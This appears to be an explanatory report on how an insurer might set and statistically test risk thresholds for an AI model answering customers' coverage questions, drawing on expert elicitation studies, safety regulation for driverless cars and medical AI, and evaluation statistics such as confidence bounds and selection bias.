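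| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team's time | Group A (per cent) | Group B (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 28, 28 |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 |

For the second task, estimates of the criminals' chance of success ranged from 27 to 45 per cent, against a baseline of 25 per cent. One expert thought the model would add 2 percentage points and two others thought it would add 20. Their estimates of its effect differed by a factor of ten even though they had the same information about the model. For a model that could solve the hardest of the five tasks, the estimates ranged from 40 to 65 per cent.

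Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that Cybench tasks are tidy puzzles while real malware development is messy, so a model's ability to solve them would change little. Testing the model on more such puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter in the real world. They recommend studies that directly measure how much a model helps people carry out a step of an attack.

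The discussion corrected some errors. One expert in Group B started at 75 per cent for the first task and came down to 30. But it also brought estimates closer together within each group without narrowing the gap between the groups. If all the experts had been in one group, they might have converged on either view, and the study would have reported much less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the short time and small sample, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

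### Quantitative risk models

That workshop covered only one step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack from beginning to end. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. This is close to the insurer's formula, except that the result is an amount of money instead of a count of harms.

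Nine experts gave estimates for one of these models, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. Covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability would have required 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds, so the team left out steps that were already very likely to succeed. A *Monte Carlo simulation* then drew a random value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times with different experts. This produces a distribution of possible yearly losses, which shows how uncertain the total is.

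The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The insurer should therefore expect more disagreement about how many attacks its assistant will face than about how likely a successful one is to do harm. One expert also seems to have ignored the baseline and gave an estimate only a third as high.

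The team also had a language model play the part of five different experts, which is much cheaper. The model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and its estimate of the increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of the human experts' estimate. The team advises against using the report's exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but published them so that experts can see where they disagree, which words like "high" and "low" wouldn't show.

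A larger panel makes the average more precise but not necessarily more accurate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon. If organisations and governments add no further safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. The interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated to how often such harms occur.

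Individual opinions can differ greatly from their average. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' average was 16.2 per cent, with a margin of error of only about 1.2 points because there were so many respondents, but the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The language models' answers varied only a fifth as much, so using them as a panel could easily give a false impression of certainty. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were interested in simulated experts because few people know both AI and the relevant risk, but some worried that the approach is new and lacks empirical validation.

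The insurer's question is more ordinary than these, and experts on it are easier to find. Claims handlers and complaints staff have seen what customers do after getting bad advice, though not from an AI model.

### How much the insurer's threshold depends on a guess

Suppose the insurer's experts settle on 4 per cent as their best guess for the chance that a missed error costs a customer more than £500, but think it could be anywhere from 1 to 16 per cent. With an exposure of 100,000 and safeguards that miss 10 per cent of errors:

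threshold on wrong answers = 20 ÷ (100,000 × 0.10 × chance of a loss)

| Chance of a loss (per cent) | Threshold on wrong answers (per cent) | Expected losses, model A | Expected losses, model B | Expected losses, model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 18 | 6 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 64 | 72 | 24 |

The insurer could accept a model that gets one question in five wrong at one end of the range, but would have to reject all three models at the other. Testing the models on ten times as many questions would make their scores more precise but the threshold no less uncertain. Setting the limit at "5.0 per cent" in a policy document would suggest too much precision, because the figure would rest on a guess that could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

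The insurer doesn't need to know the exact chance of a loss, though. Model B exceeds the tolerance if the chance is above about 4.4 per cent, model A if it is above 5 per cent, and model C only if it is above about 13.3 per cent. The experts therefore only need to judge whether the chance is likely to be above 5 per cent and whether it could be as high as 13 per cent. If they are confident that it is below 13 per cent, model C is within the tolerance on this dimension.

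The best guess can also be misleading when the range is lopsided. Murray, Quarks and colleagues turn some of their experts' ranges into a distribution whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

For the insurer, this gives (1 + 16 + 16) ÷ 6, or 5.5 per cent. The average is above the best guess of 4 per cent because the true value could be 12 points higher but only 3 points lower. At 5.5 per cent, model A causes 22 expected losses and model B almost 25, so both exceed the tolerance, although both meet it at 4 per cent.

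The other factors are uncertain too. If each of the four could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, four errors in the same direction would make the estimate of harm wrong by a factor of 16. Independent errors would tend to partly cancel out, so a typical combined error would be closer to a factor of four. But the errors may not be independent. For example, if customers ask harder questions than the insurer expects, the model will make more mistakes and reviewers will probably miss more of them.

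*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that an assessor can use the upper end of such a range to be cautious, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary requirements. The insurer would exclude every model if it used the upper end and admit them all if it used the lower end, so its choice of decision rule may matter more than the difference between the models' test scores.

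## Ways to set a threshold when the harm rate is unknown

The experts put the chance that a wrong answer causes a loss at 1 to 16 per cent. The threshold on wrong answers could therefore be anywhere from 20 down to 1.25 per cent, so the insurer needs a rule for choosing one. The table shows how models A, B and C, which get 4, 4.5 and 1.5 per cent of questions wrong, fare under several rules.

| Rule | Requirement in the example | Models that pass |
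|---|---|---|
| Best guess | At most 5 per cent wrong | A, B, C |
| No worse than present staff | At most 6 per cent wrong | A, B, C |
| No worse than the middle of the market | At most 4 per cent wrong | A, C |
| Worst plausible case | At most 1.25 per cent wrong | None |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | C, if other risks and costs are equal |
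| Least regret | Smallest possible gap from the best choice | B, if leaks count too |
| Limited exposure | At most 20 losses even in the worst case | All, with a cap on conversations |

### No worse than present staff

Suppose the insurer reviews recorded calls and finds that its telephone staff get 6 per cent of coverage questions wrong. All three models have lower error rates. The advantage of this rule is that the insurer doesn't need to know how often a missed error causes a loss, because that rate cancels out. If supervisors correct 90 per cent of the staff's errors, as the reviewers do for the assistant, and a missed error is equally likely to cause a loss in both cases, model A causes two-thirds as many losses as the staff, whether that likelihood is 1 per cent or 16 per cent.

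The assistant can still exceed the board's tolerance of 20 losses a year. If the chance of a loss is 8 per cent, model A would cause 32 losses a year and the staff would cause 48. The board would then have to ask whether it set the tolerance too low or has been overlooking a problem with its telephone service.

The harm rate no longer cancels out if customers treat written and spoken answers differently. If they are one and a half times as likely to lose money after a wrong written answer as after a wrong spoken one, model A is no better than the staff. Comparison with the staff also sets a poor standard if the existing process is poor. If nobody checks the calls, every staff error reaches a customer, so an assistant whose reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors could get 60 per cent of questions wrong and still match the staff.

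The insurer must also decide which staff to compare the models with. If its most careful employees get only 3 per cent of questions wrong, A and B fail and only C passes. British regulators face the same choice with driverless cars. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, lists three standards that Britain's law reform bodies considered: a careful and competent driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The government proposes the careful and competent driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one and because setting one could delay the cars' safety benefits.

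The Department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show soon whether a car meets such a target. Accident rates vary between types of road, some local police records are unreliable, and collision figures are available only after the government has authorised a car. Examiners would instead judge behaviour, such as how well the car anticipates hazards. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final principles are due before Parliament in 2027.

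The Department cites US research by the operator Waymo, which found that its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The Department treats this as evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver, but warns that results may differ for other operators and for future services in Britain.

The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted a similar standard on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The standard requires a car to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). In March, Japan's representative had explained that the draft relied more on monitoring and on a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, than on strict pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle regulation website.

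In a footnote to its 2022 rules on driverless vehicles, the European Commission suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, points out that the figure does not account for how well careful people drive or for the state of the art. The Commission tells manufacturers to consider both where data exist.

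This limit is clear but hard to check. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driven ten hours a day, would total about 5.5 million hours a year. If the fleet were exactly at the limit, it would have about a 58 per cent chance of going a year without a death. A fleet twice as dangerous would still have about a one-in-three chance, so a year without a death would be weak evidence that a fleet met the limit.

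The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026) also uses a comparison with existing standards rather than a numerical threshold. It tells firms that use AI in compliance work, such as checking customers against sanctions lists, to "maintain or improve standards". These firms should track both missed cases and false alarms. A firm that has never measured how many suspicious customers its staff miss will have to do that first. For lending, the guidance suggests testing whether comparable applicants get consistent outcomes, but sets no maximum gap.

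An average can also hide a group that is worse off. Under the British draft principles, driverless cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The insurer could likewise compare the assistant with its staff for each group of customers separately.

### No worse than the market

A buyer with no record of its own staff's errors can compare a model with other models, or compare its own threshold with those of other firms. If the insurer sets its threshold at the median rate of wrong answers on its shortlist, 4 per cent, A and C pass and B fails. But if it added two new models with rates of 1 and 1.2 per cent, the median would fall to 1.5 per cent and A would fail too, although it would cause no more losses. If every model on the market got at least 8 per cent of answers wrong, a model with that rate could pass and cause 32 expected losses at the best guess.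 AILuminate's grades have the same weakness, since they depend on a reference model.

In 2013 the FSB warned firms against copying limits from peers, though its principles allow them to refer to market benchmarks. The warning is easy to justify when nobody knows the rate of harm. If ten insurers use a threshold of 5 per cent because the first one did, their agreement adds no evidence that 5 per cent is safe. The insurers may also have different tolerances, or reviewers who catch different shares of errors.

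Copying the strictest firm can be wrong too. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists this as a fallacy in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"*. If a few employers adopt a very high standard for their own reasons, HSE does not treat it as a legal requirement until it has evaluated the standard and recognised it as good practice.

The market is more useful for showing what is achievable. If most assistants get 2 per cent of questions wrong and a vendor offers one that gets 4 per cent wrong at the same price, the insurer should ask why, even if 4 per cent is within its tolerance.

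### The worst plausible case

A cautious insurer could assume 16 per cent, the top of the experts' range, and reject all three models, although model C misses the threshold by only a quarter of a percentage point.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how the regulator makes decisions, supports such caution when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and too much uncertainty to assess the outcomes with confidence. The regulator then constructs credible scenarios, ranging from a "most likely" worst case to the worst case possible, depending on the degree of uncertainty. For example, it may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and control exposure strictly.

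The insurer's result depends heavily on the upper limit of what the experts consider plausible. Model C passes if that limit is 13 per cent and fails if it is 14. If the insurer also assumes that reviewers miss 20 per cent of errors instead of 10, the threshold halves to about 0.6 per cent. Using the worst value for every factor at once would usually be too pessimistic.

The rule can also be biased against the new option. If the insurer rejects all three models, its staff will keep answering the questions. Under the same worst-case assumption, with supervisors correcting 90 per cent of errors, the staff would cause 96 losses a year, more than any of the models. HSE similarly notes that safety measures often reduce one risk and increase another. For example, a ban on one solvent may lead firms to use a more dangerous one.

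Assuming the worst case is most useful for grave and irreversible harms. The insurer could reasonably do so for attacks that could reveal a protected address, and use a less extreme assumption for losses it can repay.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety specialists call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

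This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a firm adopts a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Suppose the insurer has chosen model A, the average loss is £2,000, and a second review costing £40,000 a year would halve the share of missed errors. The value of the review depends on the unknown harm rate.

| Chance of a loss (per cent) | Losses prevented a year | Value of preventing them | Cost divided by value |
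|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | £4,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | £16,000 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 32 | £64,000 | 0.6 |

At the best guess of 4 per cent, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the review. Under ALARP, the insurer would have to buy it unless a cost of 2.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. As UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators, notes, HSE says the disproportion must always be gross but does not define "gross". It suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. HSE also accepts a larger disproportion where the initial risk is larger, so whether the insurer must buy the review still depends partly on the rate of harm.

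These duties concern health and safety, so the insurer would be adapting the idea to financial losses. The idea could be useful because a threshold alone gives a firm no reason to improve once its model has passed. Model A meets the 5 per cent threshold with 16 expected losses. If a change to its instructions would prevent half of them at almost no cost, ALARP would require the change, whatever the exact chance of a loss. ALARP would also require choosing model C over model A if their prices and other risks were equal.

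ALARP works best where regulators and industry have agreed on good practice, because an inspector can then compare a firm's safeguards with a known standard. For new technology, HSE tells firms to follow existing good practice as far as they can and then consider what else would reduce the risk. This leaves a lot to the judgement of firms, which may overestimate the costs of reducing the risk.

The insurer can combine the rule with a fixed limit. HSE distinguishes between unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks. The insurer could treat more than 20 expected losses as unacceptable and, even within that limit, reduce the number as far as is reasonably practicable.

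### Least regret

The *regret* of a choice is how much more harm it causes than the best available choice for the true harm rate. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who can't assign probabilities should choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If only wrong answers count, model C is best at every rate, so choosing it can never cause regret. The rule becomes useful when leaks count too. Suppose the board considers each percentage point of leaks in the attack test to be as bad as eight losses a year. This adds 16 to A's expected losses, 4 to B's and 40 to C's.

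| Chance of a loss (per cent) | Total harm, A | Total harm, B | Total harm, C | Regret, A | Regret, B | Regret, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 11.5 | 0 | 33 |
| 4 | 32 | 22 | 46 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| 16 | 80 | 76 | 64 | 16 | 12 | 0 |

The largest regret is 16 for A, 12 for B and 33 for C, so the insurer would choose B. If it compared only the worst-case totals, it would choose C, which causes at most 64 units of harm. But if the true rate turned out to be low, choosing C would mean accepting many more leaks to avoid very few losses.

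Least regret suits decisions in which too much caution and too little are both expensive. It does not keep the insurer within its tolerance, since B would still cause 72 losses a year at the top of the range. It also gives the ends of the range, however unlikely, as much influence as the best guess. If the experts had put the upper limit above 23 per cent, the rule would have chosen C. Adding a model to the shortlist can change the result too, as with rescaled averages.

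### Limiting exposure until data arrive

An insurer that does not know how harmful each use is can limit the number of uses. Suppose it keeps its veto on models that leak in more than 1 per cent of attacks, which leaves only B. At 2,000,000 conversations a year, B would cause 72 losses in the worst case, so the cap that keeps the expected number at 20 is:

2,000,000 × 20 ÷ 72 ≈ 556,000 conversations a year

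The same calculation gives 625,000 for A and about 1,670,000 for C. Only coverage questions can cause these losses, so capping those questions would make more sense for the insurer. With that cap, B could answer about 27,800 of the 100,000 coverage questions and all of the routine ones, and the assistant would keep most of its usefulness.

The staff would have to answer the other 72,200 coverage questions. In the worst case, they would cause about 69 losses, bringing the total to 89, compared with 72 if B answered everything. The cap limits the harm from the assistant but may increase the harm to customers overall. A cap is still worth considering because the insurer's comparison between B and the staff may be wrong, and a year of limited use would help to test it. With the cap, the insurer would expect the assistant to cause about one loss if the chance is 1 per cent, five if it is 4 per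 cent and 20 if it is 16 per cent. The insurer would need to follow up with customers to find the losses, some of which may emerge only after the year ends.

A cap is much less effective against attacks. Someone who wants another customer's data may need only one conversation, so cutting conversations by 72 per cent may not cut leaks by as much.

The EU has limited driverless vehicles in a similar way. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to sell them for certain uses with exemptions from some approval rules, as long as they register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opens the way to unlimited numbers for one use, automated parking. The Commission points to technology ready for large-scale use and to new international rules on steering and braking. It also added safety tests and a maximum speed of 30 kilometres an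 hour. The European Commission (2025) had told a member of the European Parliament that it planned to extend the other uses to large series by 2026. Starting with slow vehicles in car parks makes sense when the crash rate is uncertain, because a crash there is likely to do less damage. But this reasoning would support a cap of 1,000 or 2,000 just as well as the 1,500 the EU chose.

Utah is testing medical AI in stages. Its pilot lets a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). For the first 250 patients, doctors review the renewals before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. The system may not prescribe new drugs, change treatment or handle controlled substances.

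The first results from Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah show why a pre-launch figure is a poor basis for a threshold. Deseret News (2026) reported in January that Doctronic had said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The 99 and 91 per cent figures may measure slightly different things, the sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. But if the figures are comparable, the rate of disagreement was nine times what the company had suggested.

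Counting disagreements does not measure harm. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office says it wants to establish safety before measuring most of the benefits. This justifies using stages, but not the specific figure of 250. If the system made a dangerous error for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing no such error among the first 250. HSE warns against treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk.

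Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, asking for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The office's reply is a good defence of the first stage, when a doctor can stop a bad renewal, but a weaker one of the second, when the patient may already have the drug before a doctor reviews the decision.

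A staged release also needs a rule for moving to the next stage. The insurer could require evidence that the chance of a loss is below about 4.4 per cent, which is low enough for B to handle all the coverage questions within the tolerance. If its only rule is to lift the cap after a year, it will have delayed the risk without learning how large it is.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

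A rough number is useful because people can apply it consistently and challenge it. Two departments with the same threshold will treat the same model alike. When the Commission published its limit for driverless vehicles, the JRC could identify exactly what the figure left out, which would have been harder with a phrase such as "acceptably safe". Campos and colleagues add that AI developers who state no tolerance still set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and most outsiders can't tell what it is. Similarly, an insurer that launched model A without a threshold would be accepting between 4 and 64 losses a year, whether or not it had worked this out.

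The objection to a numerical threshold is that people forget how rough it is. A manager who sees "5 per cent" in a policy may reject a model that gets 5.1 per cent of questions wrong and accept one that gets 4.9 per cent wrong. By the best guess, the two models differ by less than one loss a year, while uncertainty about the chance of a loss changes the result by a factor of 16. HSE warns that numerical risk estimates, used alone, can lead to decisions that do not achieve adequate safety. It wants decision-makers to combine them with other information from engineering and operations.

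Whether to set a number depends largely on whether anyone will find out if it is wrong. The insurer can follow up customers who received wrong answers and replace its guess of 4 per cent within a year or two. The Department for Transport would need much longer to learn whether a small fleet had met a target for fewer collisions, so its decision to assess behaviour instead is reasonable. But an examiner who judges whether a car anticipates hazards well enough is also applying a threshold, and without a number it is harder to tell whether two examiners are applying the same one.

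The insurer can reduce the false precision by recording the assumptions next to the threshold. Its policy could state that the limit is about 5 per cent if 4 per cent of missed errors cause a loss, and that the experts' range would allow limits from 1.25 to 20 per cent. It could also commit the insurer to recalculating the limit once it has followed up 100 missed errors. A manager would then know to ask about the 4 per cent assumption before rejecting a model at 5.1 per cent.

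## Testing whether a model meets its thresholds

A manager choosing between a model that gets 4.9 per cent of questions wrong and one that gets 5.1 per cent wrong also needs to know how accurate those scores are. The insurer can't test a model on every question its customers will ask, so it estimates the model's error rate from a sample. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, points out that such estimates are noisy. When a model's answers vary at random, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

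Suppose the insurer asked each of its models 1,000 coverage questions, drawn at random from those customers ask. Model B got 45 wrong, or 4.5 per cent. Its *true rate*, the share of all such questions it would get wrong, could be higher, because the sample may have contained unusually few of the questions it gets wrong.

### Upper bounds and sample sizes

Statisticians allow for this with a *confidence bound*. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the highest true error rate at which a result as good as the one observed would occur 5 per cent of the time. For 45 wrong answers in 1,000, it is about 5.7 per cent. At that rate, model B would cause almost 23 losses a year above £500. Because the bound is above the 5 per cent threshold, the insurer has not yet shown that B meets it.

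A tester can check a model against a threshold without calculating the bound. With *n* questions and a threshold *t*, the model passes if:

wrong answers ≤ *n* × *t* − 1.645 × √(*n* × *t* × (1 − *t*))

The second term allows for luck, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off 5 per cent of a normal distribution. For 1,000 questions and a threshold of 5 per cent, the limit is 50 − 11.3, or 38 wrong answers after rounding down.

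| Model | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Upper bound (per cent) | Questions needed to pass at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5.1 | 1,290 |
| B | 45 | 5.7 | 5,140 |
| C | 15 | 2.3 | 105 |

Only C passes. B needs far more questions than the others because its score is so close to the threshold, and halving that distance quadruples the number of questions needed.

The table uses the Wilson interval. A simpler textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives about 4,650 questions for B, which is slightly too few. It also gives an upper bound of zero for a model that made no errors in ten questions, although ten questions can't rule out errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson and Jeffreys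 intervals did best on artificial pass-or-fail data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the Agresti-Coull interval, which is closely related to Wilson's. With 1,000 questions, the choice between these three intervals makes little difference to the insurer.

### The rule of three

When a test produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is easy to calculate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For example, 300 attacks without a leak support a leak rate below about 1 per cent, because a model that leaked in 1 per cent of attacks would complete 300 attacks without a leak only about 5 per cent of the time.

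For grave harms, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. To show that attacks reveal a protected address less than once in 100,000 attempts, the insurer would need about 300,000 trials without a leak. A single leak would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials. Even a model that leaks once in 200,000 attempts, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 trials without a leak. Denying the assistant access to protected addresses would take less work than proving that it keeps them secret.

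### Accepting a bad model or rejecting a good one

A test can lead the insurer to accept a model whose true rate is above the threshold, or to reject one whose true rate is below it. With a fixed number of questions, the insurer can make one of these errors rarer only by making the other more common. The table compares three rules for a test of 1,000 questions.

| True rate of wrong answers (per cent) | Expected losses a year | Chance of passing if the model must be shown to meet the threshold (38 wrong or fewer) | Chance of passing if its score must meet the threshold (50 or fewer) | Chance of passing unless it is shown to breach the threshold (61 or fewer) |
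|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 4 | 16 | 41% | 95% | over 99% |
| 4.5 | 18 | 16% | 80% | 99% |
| 6 | 24 | under 1% | 10% | 59% |
| 7 | 28 | under 1% | under 1% | 15% |

The limit of 38 almost never lets through a model with a true rate of 6 per cent, but it rejects a model with a true rate of 4.5 per cent five times out of six. The limit of 61 almost never rejects a good model, but it lets through most models with a true rate of 6 per cent. All three rules use the same 5 per cent threshold and the same test, so the threshold alone doesn't determine how much risk the insurer is taking. Someone also has to decide who bears the burden of proof, which is a question of risk appetite.

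Requiring proof that a model is good enough can lead to more customer losses, though a board with a low appetite for mistakes that cost customers money would probably want that proof. If the telephone staff cause 24 losses a year, rejecting a model with a true rate of 4.5 per cent would result in six more losses a year than accepting it.

The usual 5 per cent error level is a statistical convention, and an insurer can choose another. Its board could state its appetite as two numbers, such as a limit of 5 per cent wrong answers and a maximum 5 per cent chance that a model breaching that limit passes the test. It might lower that maximum chance to 1 per cent for leaks and raise it to 20 per cent for needless refusals.

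More questions reduce both errors, but the number needed rises quickly. With 5,140 questions, a model whose true rate is 4.5 per cent has only an even chance of passing, because it will score above 4.5 per cent about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 11,400 questions. If claims staff took three minutes to mark each answer, marking would take 570 hours. The insurer might do better to spend some of those hours finding out how often a missed error costs a customer money, which is far less certain than B's score.

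### Why the best score on a list is too good

Suppose a firm accepts any model that scores 5 per cent or better on 1,000 questions. A model with a true rate of 6 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of passing. If the firm tests 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

The firm would then very probably buy a model that breaches its threshold, and the test result would appear to justify the purchase. This is *selection bias*, which arises because choosing the best of many scores favours lucky models as well as good ones. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions, so the chance would be below 88 per cent, but still well above 10 per cent.

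Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each, and checked how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They adjusted the average excess for sample size to estimate how much luck inflates the leader's published score. The method accounts for models failing on the same tasks.

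On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 percentage points of that score. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Each leader came first in only about 30 per cent of the samples, and 13 models were too close to tell apart. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Private benchmarks have the same problem, because the inflation comes from the limited number of tasks and occurs even if no model was trained on them.

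The remedy is to test the winner again on questions that played no part in choosing it. In the example of 20 bad models, the winner would again have about a 10 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that a bad model gets through both tests falls to about 9 per cent. If the second test allowed only 38 wrong answers, almost no bad models would get through. But if the winner fails and the firm gives the same questions to the runner-up, then to the model in third place, it is again using them to choose a model.

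With only three models to compare, the insurer is less likely to choose one because of a lucky score. C's 2.5-point lead over A on wrong answers is far larger than luck would plausibly produce. A and B differ by half a point, but two such scores typically differ by about 0.9 points by chance, so the insurer doesn't really know which of them makes fewer errors.

### Several thresholds at once

Only Model B's scores met all four of the insurer's veto thresholds. Suppose the insurer based them on 1,000 attacks to test for leaks, 500 questions for each customer group, and 1,000 legitimate questions each to measure wrong answers and refusals.

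| Dimension | Threshold | Model B's score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (per cent) | 5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Privacy leaks (per cent) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.02 |
| Group gap (percentage points) | 3 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Needless refusals (per cent) | 10 | 9 | 10.6 |

All four of B's scores are within their thresholds, but their upper bounds all exceed them, so the insurer hasn't shown that B meets any of the four. With the same scores, B would pass on refusals with about 2,440 questions, and on leaks and the group gap with about 1,200 trials each. Wrong answers would still be the most expensive to test.

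If a model must pass all four tests to be accepted, the insurer doesn't need to make each test stricter to account for running several. Suppose a model breaches only the limit on leaks. It has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, however well it does on the other three. But requiring a model to pass every test makes the insurer more likely to reject a good one, which can fail any of the four. If a good model had an 80 per cent chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all four only 41 per cent of the time.

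The insurer needs a correction when it tests many models and will accept any that passes. If 20 models are all barely above the limit on wrong answers, the chance that at least one gets 38 or fewer wrong is about 59 per cent. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a model by the number of models. With 20 models, each may have only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing wrongly, which lowers the number of wrong answers allowed in the test from 38 to about 30. Model C, with 15 wrong answers, would still pass.

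### Choosing settings with a guarantee

A firm can also adjust a single model, for example by changing how readily it declines to answer. Each setting is in effect another candidate, so trying many and keeping the best creates the same bias. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos et al., 2021) deals with this by treating every setting as a separate hypothesis.

Suppose the insurer tries five settings of model A on 1,000 questions that need an answer.

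| Setting | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Needless refusals (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strictest) | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 |
| 3 | 31 | 12 |
| 4 | 37 | 7 |
| 5 (most lenient) | 44 | 4 |

For each setting, the insurer starts by assuming that the true rate of wrong answers is above 5 per cent, and keeps the setting only if the results are good enough to reject that assumption. With a Bonferroni correction for five settings, the limit is about 33 wrong answers, so settings 1 to 3 pass.

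The insurer can do better by deciding in advance to test the settings from strictest to most lenient and to stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5 per cent, with a limit of 38, so setting 4 passes as well. No correction is necessary because a bad setting can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence does, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests 200 possible cut-offs for when a language model should answer in this way. It notes that the guarantee holds even if errors don't fall steadily from one cut-off to the next.

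The guarantee of Learn then Test is:

probability that every setting kept has a true rate of at most α ≥ 1 − δ

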